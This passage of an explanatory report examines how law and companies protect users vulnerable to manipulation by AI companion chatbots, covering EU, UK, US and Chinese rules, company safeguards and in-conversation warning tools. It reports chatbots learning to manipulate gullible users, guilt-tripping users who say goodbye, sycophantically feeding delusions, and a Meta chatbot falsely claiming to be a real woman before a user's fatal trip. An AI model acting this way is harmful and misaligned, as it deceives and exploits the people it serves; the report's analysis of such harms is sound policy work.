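With different figures, a different measure would work better. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes that the high-risk approach can be more efficient when many of the cases arise in the high-risk group. Users in a 2% group would have to be at 49 times everyone else's risk to account for half of the cases. That is possible if a chatbot learns to manipulate only its most gullible users, as models did in the training experiment with simulated users. The example also treats all cases as equally serious, although a psychotic episode is much worse than an unwanted subscription.

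When a state is rare, a larger share of a detector's flags are wrong. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% for suicidal planning, the detector in the example would find 1,200 people in every million users and wrongly flag almost 50,000 others. But explicit statements should be easier to recognise than a bad month, and a detector with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about 1,000.

Most of the people a general limit affects would never have been harmed without it. Halving a 0.3% risk, for example, spares about one user in 670. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* argues that this weakens public support for such limits and gives prevention an "individualising pull" towards people who look most at risk. But people at high risk do not always benefit most, as *The High-benefit Approach* points out about medical treatment. A user with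 long-standing delusions may ignore a warning that would stop someone who had only slept badly.

### Listed groups in European law

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited two kinds of manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025. Penalties can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Evans and Nance's *Prohibited Practices under the AI Act*.

Article 5(1)(a) protects everyone. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation. This matters for chatbots because a model can learn manipulative behaviour from its training.

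Article 5(1)(b) protects groups by banning AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only if significant harm follows or is likely. EPR, a European network of services for people with disabilities, notes that the Commission's guidelines specifically mention cognitive limitations. The article's list covers poverty, which can be temporary, but not grief or loneliness. A regulator who wanted to act against an AI companion that exploited a widow's loneliness would probably have to rely on Article 5(1)(a) and prove that the technique was manipulative.

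Both bans cover only influence that goes beyond "lawful persuasion", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The requirement of significant harm may be a bigger obstacle to applying the bans to AI companions. One plea that keeps someone talking for another ten minutes does no significant harm, though a thousand such pleas over two years might.

Consumer law covers smaller harms. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, authorities normally judge a practice by how it would affect an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and careful. If the practice targets particularly vulnerable people, authorities can judge it from those people's point of view instead. The directive attributes this vulnerability to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and by including credulity it evidently treats susceptibility as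 a trait.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the directive. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new list keeps disability, age and credulity and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The old directive already used similar words, but only in its rules on aggressive selling. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the change as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances, not only from belonging to a category.

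The change would bring European law closer to the evidence on temporary states, though the word "gravity" limits it. A husband's death would presumably count, but a sleepless night might well not, even though it made students much more likely to sign a false statement. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaigning organisation European Digital Rights, mentions exhaustion and loneliness among the conditions that can change how someone responds to commercial pressure. She argues that the line between average and vulnerable consumers is hard to maintain when companies can infer such weaknesses from people's behaviour.

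### An off switch or a ban

The Digital Fairness Act would also protect everyone. Its Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whatever the trader's business model. A blacklist of ten practices includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A companion chatbot that answers a goodbye with "You're leaving already?" encourages the user to keep using the service, so the proposed rules could plausibly apply to it. It is less clear whether a chatbot's messages count as part of an interface.

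Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as endless scrolling and certain interactions with AI. 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese financial site's report on a draft that leaked shortly before publication, describes the latter as AI systems that use simulated relationships to prolong a conversation. Companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that users opt in.

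The choice of default matters more if susceptibility is temporary. A person who is exhausted, lonely and attached to a companion is unlikely to look for a way to turn off a feature that makes it more attractive. They could turn the feature off in a better month and it would stay off, but they would have to think of it in time. Having it off by default would protect people who never open the settings, and anyone who wanted it could still turn it on.

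In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue for strong limits on manipulative design because it is a predictable result of businesses that earn money from people's attention. If so, companies will have a reason to manipulate anyone who responds, whatever group that person belongs to. In a statement from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), an American think tank, Patrick Grady objects to the whole category of "addictive" design. He says that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a rule against "excessive" use might as well cover books and television. He is right that engagement isn't addiction, and the word "addictive" may claim more than research can support. But a law can stop an AI companion from ignoring a user's goodbye without settling whether users are addicted.

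The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. If the Parliament and the member states adopt it, companies will have a year after it enters into force to comply, and fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

The Commission had proposed a separate law for children, the KIDS Act, on 17 September 2026. In *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Under the KIDS Act, companions open to minors and many general chatbots could not simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a company could test for a harm that may appear only over time. One option might be a trial like the British one of warm and cool chatbots, in which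 a difference in attachment appeared within four weeks. But those participants were adults, and few companies would want to run such a trial on children.

### Britain, the United States and China

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, goes furthest among regulators in treating vulnerability as changeable. Its 2021 guidance defines a vulnerable customer as someone who, because of personal circumstances, is especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm doesn't take appropriate care. These circumstances include poor health, little ability to withstand a financial shock, low confidence with money, and life events such as bereavement or losing a job. Under the guidance, vulnerability is a spectrum, and any customer may become vulnerable. The guidance does not govern AI companions as such, but it shows that a regulator can ask firms to respond to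 temporary states while still addressing lasting problems.

This definition is so broad that about half of British adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in the Authority's October 2020 survey, which was taken during the pandemic. A bank that would have to treat half its customers as special cases might do better to make its ordinary service safer, which would be Rose's population approach.

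American states have passed narrower laws. New York's, in effect since 5 November 2025, requires companion chatbots to have a way of detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also remind every user, at the start and at least every three hours of continuous use, that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in effect since 1 January 2026, also requires a suicide protocol for everyone, but it requires three-hourly reminders to take a break only for users the company knows to be minors. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a further bill to protect children from companion chatbots, and that opponents of the industry regarded the veto as a victory for the industry.

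Claypool works for Public Citizen, an American consumer organisation that has written a model law for other states. It would bar minors from using companion chatbots and remove human-like features from other chatbots that minors use. These features include expressing emotion, urging users to come back for companionship, and praising them so excessively that a reasonable user would think the praise was designed to create attachment. Public Citizen says vulnerable adults also need further protection, but calls protecting children the obvious first step.

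Age is easy to define and few people object to protecting children, but age is a poor guide to who is harmed. Claypool recounts the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man who had recently had a stroke. A Meta chatbot told him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York, and he died after a fall on his way there. No rule for minors would have covered him. A rule about disability might have, if the company had known about the stroke, and a rule that barred chatbots from claiming to be human to any user would have covered him too.

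In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI that combined all three designs. They required a guardian's consent for minors to use emotional companions and prohibited chatbots from imitating an elderly user's relatives. They also required providers to look for extreme emotion and dependence, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke explicitly of suicide. For everyone, the draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave, and it barred providers from designing products with the goal of replacing human company or causing dependence.

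| Rule | Listed groups | Temporary states | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | | | Ban on seriously harmful manipulation |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Age, disability, social or economic situation | Hardship, where it is temporary | |
| EU consumer law now | Infirmity, age, credulity | Grave misfortune, in aggressive selling | Test of the average consumer |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Disability, age, credulity | Grave misfortune or circumstance | Ban on manipulative interfaces; off switches |
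| KIDS Act (proposed) | Minors | | |
| UK financial guidance | | Life events, ill health, money trouble | |
| New York | | Suicide protocol | Reminders that the companion is not human |
| California | Break reminders for known minors | Suicide protocol | Notice that the companion is AI, if users might be misled |
| China's draft of December 2025 | Minors, elderly people | Detection of distress and dependence | Two-hour reminders, easy exit |

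Under the American laws, a user's condition triggers action only in a crisis, when the user already speaks of suicide. The laws don't cover a user who has just moved to a new city and stopped sleeping, although it may be easier to help at that earlier point. The European bans that cover everyone would help such a user, but the one in force requires proof of significant harm and the others are not yet law.

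### What companies have changed

Companies have mostly acted after deaths and lawsuits. In 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide at 14, sued Character.AI. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) reports that the company later limited under-18s to two hours a day while phasing out their access to open-ended chats. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. Claypool reports that they allege OpenAI twice loosened ChatGPT's rules on conversations about suicide in the year before he died. ChatGPT had previously refused to discuss suicide, but the new rules required it to help users "feel heard" and never to quit the conversation.

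To protect minors, a company has to know which users are minors. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from signs such as how long an account has existed and the times of day when it is active. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age with a selfie. Group protection is awkward in this respect, because a company must check everyone to protect a few. Even accurate age estimates would not show that the restrictions make minors safer.

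Reminders to take a break, which ChatGPT has shown in long sessions since August 2025, are less intrusive. They are also easy to dismiss, and there is little public evidence that they reduce harm. On an app designed to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, a reminder may lead them to the moment when the pressure to stay is strongest.

OpenAI has also trained its models to recognise distress, delusions and excessive attachment and to point users towards other people. In October 2025 it reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in these conversations by 65% to 80%. That is a large improvement by the company's own standard, but it doesn't measure what happened to users. Safeguards can also weaken when users most need them. After Raine's death, OpenAI acknowledged that they worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, which is consistent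 with the tests on real delusional conversations.

A company can make a model less sycophantic without knowing who is vulnerable. When GPT-4o and a newer OpenAI model answered the same messages from deluded users, the newer model fed their delusions far less often. No company safeguard described here has stronger evidence, although this test too measured the models' replies and not whether users became ill. A user who is well today benefits from the change during a sleepless week next year, without having to tell anyone about it. But a company may lose users to a more flattering rival, so voluntary changes of this kind may not last.

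Claypool mentions a former OpenAI researcher's proposal that the company publish quarterly figures on its users' mental health. Outsiders could then see whether warning signs became rarer after the company added a safeguard, provided it did not change how it counted them. Publishing the figures would not protect anyone directly.

### Warnings during the conversation

Other tools help users directly, such as the labels Smith and colleagues used to greatly reduce a manipulative chatbot's influence. They had first watched 12 volunteers use an early version with a panel listing every tactic the chatbot had used so far. Hardly anyone used the panel, because it held too much information and distracted them from the conversation. Short tags directly beneath a message worked better. One volunteer had felt the chatbot pushing them but could not tell how until a tag named the tactic.

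A similar tool had a smaller effect. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested an animated dog that monitors a conversation from the side of the browser. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, favoured certain brands or slipped in things they hadn't asked for. People without the dog followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, while those it warned at the moment of manipulation followed 53.7%.

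Three other versions had no statistically significant effect. Two taught people about the tactics beforehand, and the third warned them at the right moment but also made them write a reply. People who had to write a reply followed 63.0% of the recommendations. Chance could explain the difference between that rate and the rate for people who had no dog, or for those who only saw the warning. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment shows that a simple warning can help, but it cannot show that writing a reply spoils the benefit.

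The warnings changed what people did without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Whichever version they had, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. Participants flagged flattery in only 4% of cases, and it produced the highest rate of compliance, 77%. People who were good at recognising misinformation flagged more messages but did not follow fewer recommendations. People's confidence that they can spot a chatbot's manipulation is therefore weak evidence that they can resist it.

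People who trusted AI more also complied more, with a correlation of .22. This difference between people creates a problem for any monitoring tool that users must install themselves, because those who trust their chatbot most are probably the least likely to install one.

Neither experiment tested people who loved the chatbot. A warning about a stranger's travel advice may be easier to accept than one about a companion of two years. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite research showing that people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, and that a mistaken monitor can turn people away from accurate information. False alarms matter most in long use, when even a tool that is usually right may raise dozens of them.

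### What protection costs

Restricting adults for their own good is paternalistic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he wants to "treat adult users like adults". The objection is strong against rules that ration adults' time or ban AI companions altogether. It is weaker against limits on manipulation, such as a rule against guilt-tripping users who say goodbye, because these restrict what the company does and leave users as free as before.

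Some adults want the behaviour that a limit would remove. A user may enjoy a role-play in which a jealous boyfriend begs her to stay, knowing that it is fiction. Leaving this behaviour off by default but letting her turn it on would respect her wishes. She might still make that choice on a bad night and then regret it. A company could reduce that risk by asking her again a week later, at midday.

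Companions also help some people, and a restriction can take that help away. Psychiatric Times lists people who may benefit, including those who are isolated or housebound and those who find conversation difficult and want to practise. Claypool, who is hostile to the industry, cites a survey of 1,000 students who used the companion Replika, in which 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. He also cites a study in which talking to a companion for 15 minutes a day relieved loneliness better than watching YouTube. The students were judging their own past, and the loneliness study lasted only a week. But 3% is still a meaningful share of users, and a group rule that excluded everyone with a history of depression might shut out many of them.

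Even a justified restriction can do harm if it comes suddenly, because withdrawing a companion overnight may create the loss and isolation that make a person vulnerable. When Character.AI announced its limits, young users wrote in online forums about losing the only "person" who listened to them. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it for paying customers after people who had grown attached to it protested. In notes on its model law, Public Citizen says that abrupt changes have set off mental health crises, and recommends winding down access gradually for existing users while admitting no new ones.

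Responding to a person's state requires surveillance. To notice that someone is grieving or has not slept, a system must read their messages or track when they are active, and many people tell a companion things they have told nobody else. In the invented example, the detector would examine all 980,000 people outside the high-risk group to find 1,568 cases. The 44,100 people it wrongly flagged might find that their companion had become more guarded or had started suggesting a therapist, without knowing why, and some might then stop confiding at all.

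A system that can detect distress can also exploit it. Some models already use a customer's stated anxiety or lack of money to sell to them, and signs of distress that prompt a system to show a helpline number could also prompt it to make a sales offer. According to Claypool, Replika's makers knew from internal research that their heaviest users often had serious troubles, such as bipolar disorder, terminal illness, divorce or a lost job. The company could have used that knowledge to protect these users or to keep them paying. A law that requires companies to detect vulnerability therefore also needs to ban them from using what they find for anything except protecting the user. Public Citizen's model law would set a similar limit by letting companies collect and store only information that does not conflict with the user's interests.

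The Digital Fairness Act takes a more cautious approach to personal data. It prohibits harmful personalised pricing when a trader knows with reasonable certainty that a customer is a minor or vulnerable, but it does not require traders to process extra data to find out. This avoids giving traders a legal excuse for surveillance, but it also gives them a reason to avoid finding out which customers are minors or vulnerable. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog adds that the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising leaves it out.

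A manipulation detector doesn't have to belong to the company that sells the companion chatbot. The model behind Poonsiriwong's dog is freely available, and a later version might run entirely on the user's own computer, so nobody else would see the conversation. The detector would look for manipulation in the chatbot's messages rather than weakness in the user's, so it would produce little that a company could exploit.

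Teaching people how chatbots work is the least restrictive remedy. The psychiatrists who treated the woman searching for her dead brother recommended this "AI literacy" alongside regulation and safer products. Critics answer that this makes users responsible for a danger companies create, much as the gambling industry has drawn attention to problem gamblers and away from its machines. AI companies also expect users to remember that chatbots are text predictors, while advertising them as near-superhuman and giving them human voices.

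The evidence on teaching people about manipulation in advance is mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a review of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that learning about manipulative tactics helped people tell reliable information from unreliable. They also cite five studies with 7,286 participants, in which people learned to identify emotional manipulation but got no better at judging what was true unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. That agrees with the result for the dog, where a warning at the right moment helped and lessons beforehand had no clear effect. Literacy may still help someone who is rested and mildly curious about a chatbot's claims, but it did not protect the sleepless woman looking for her brother.
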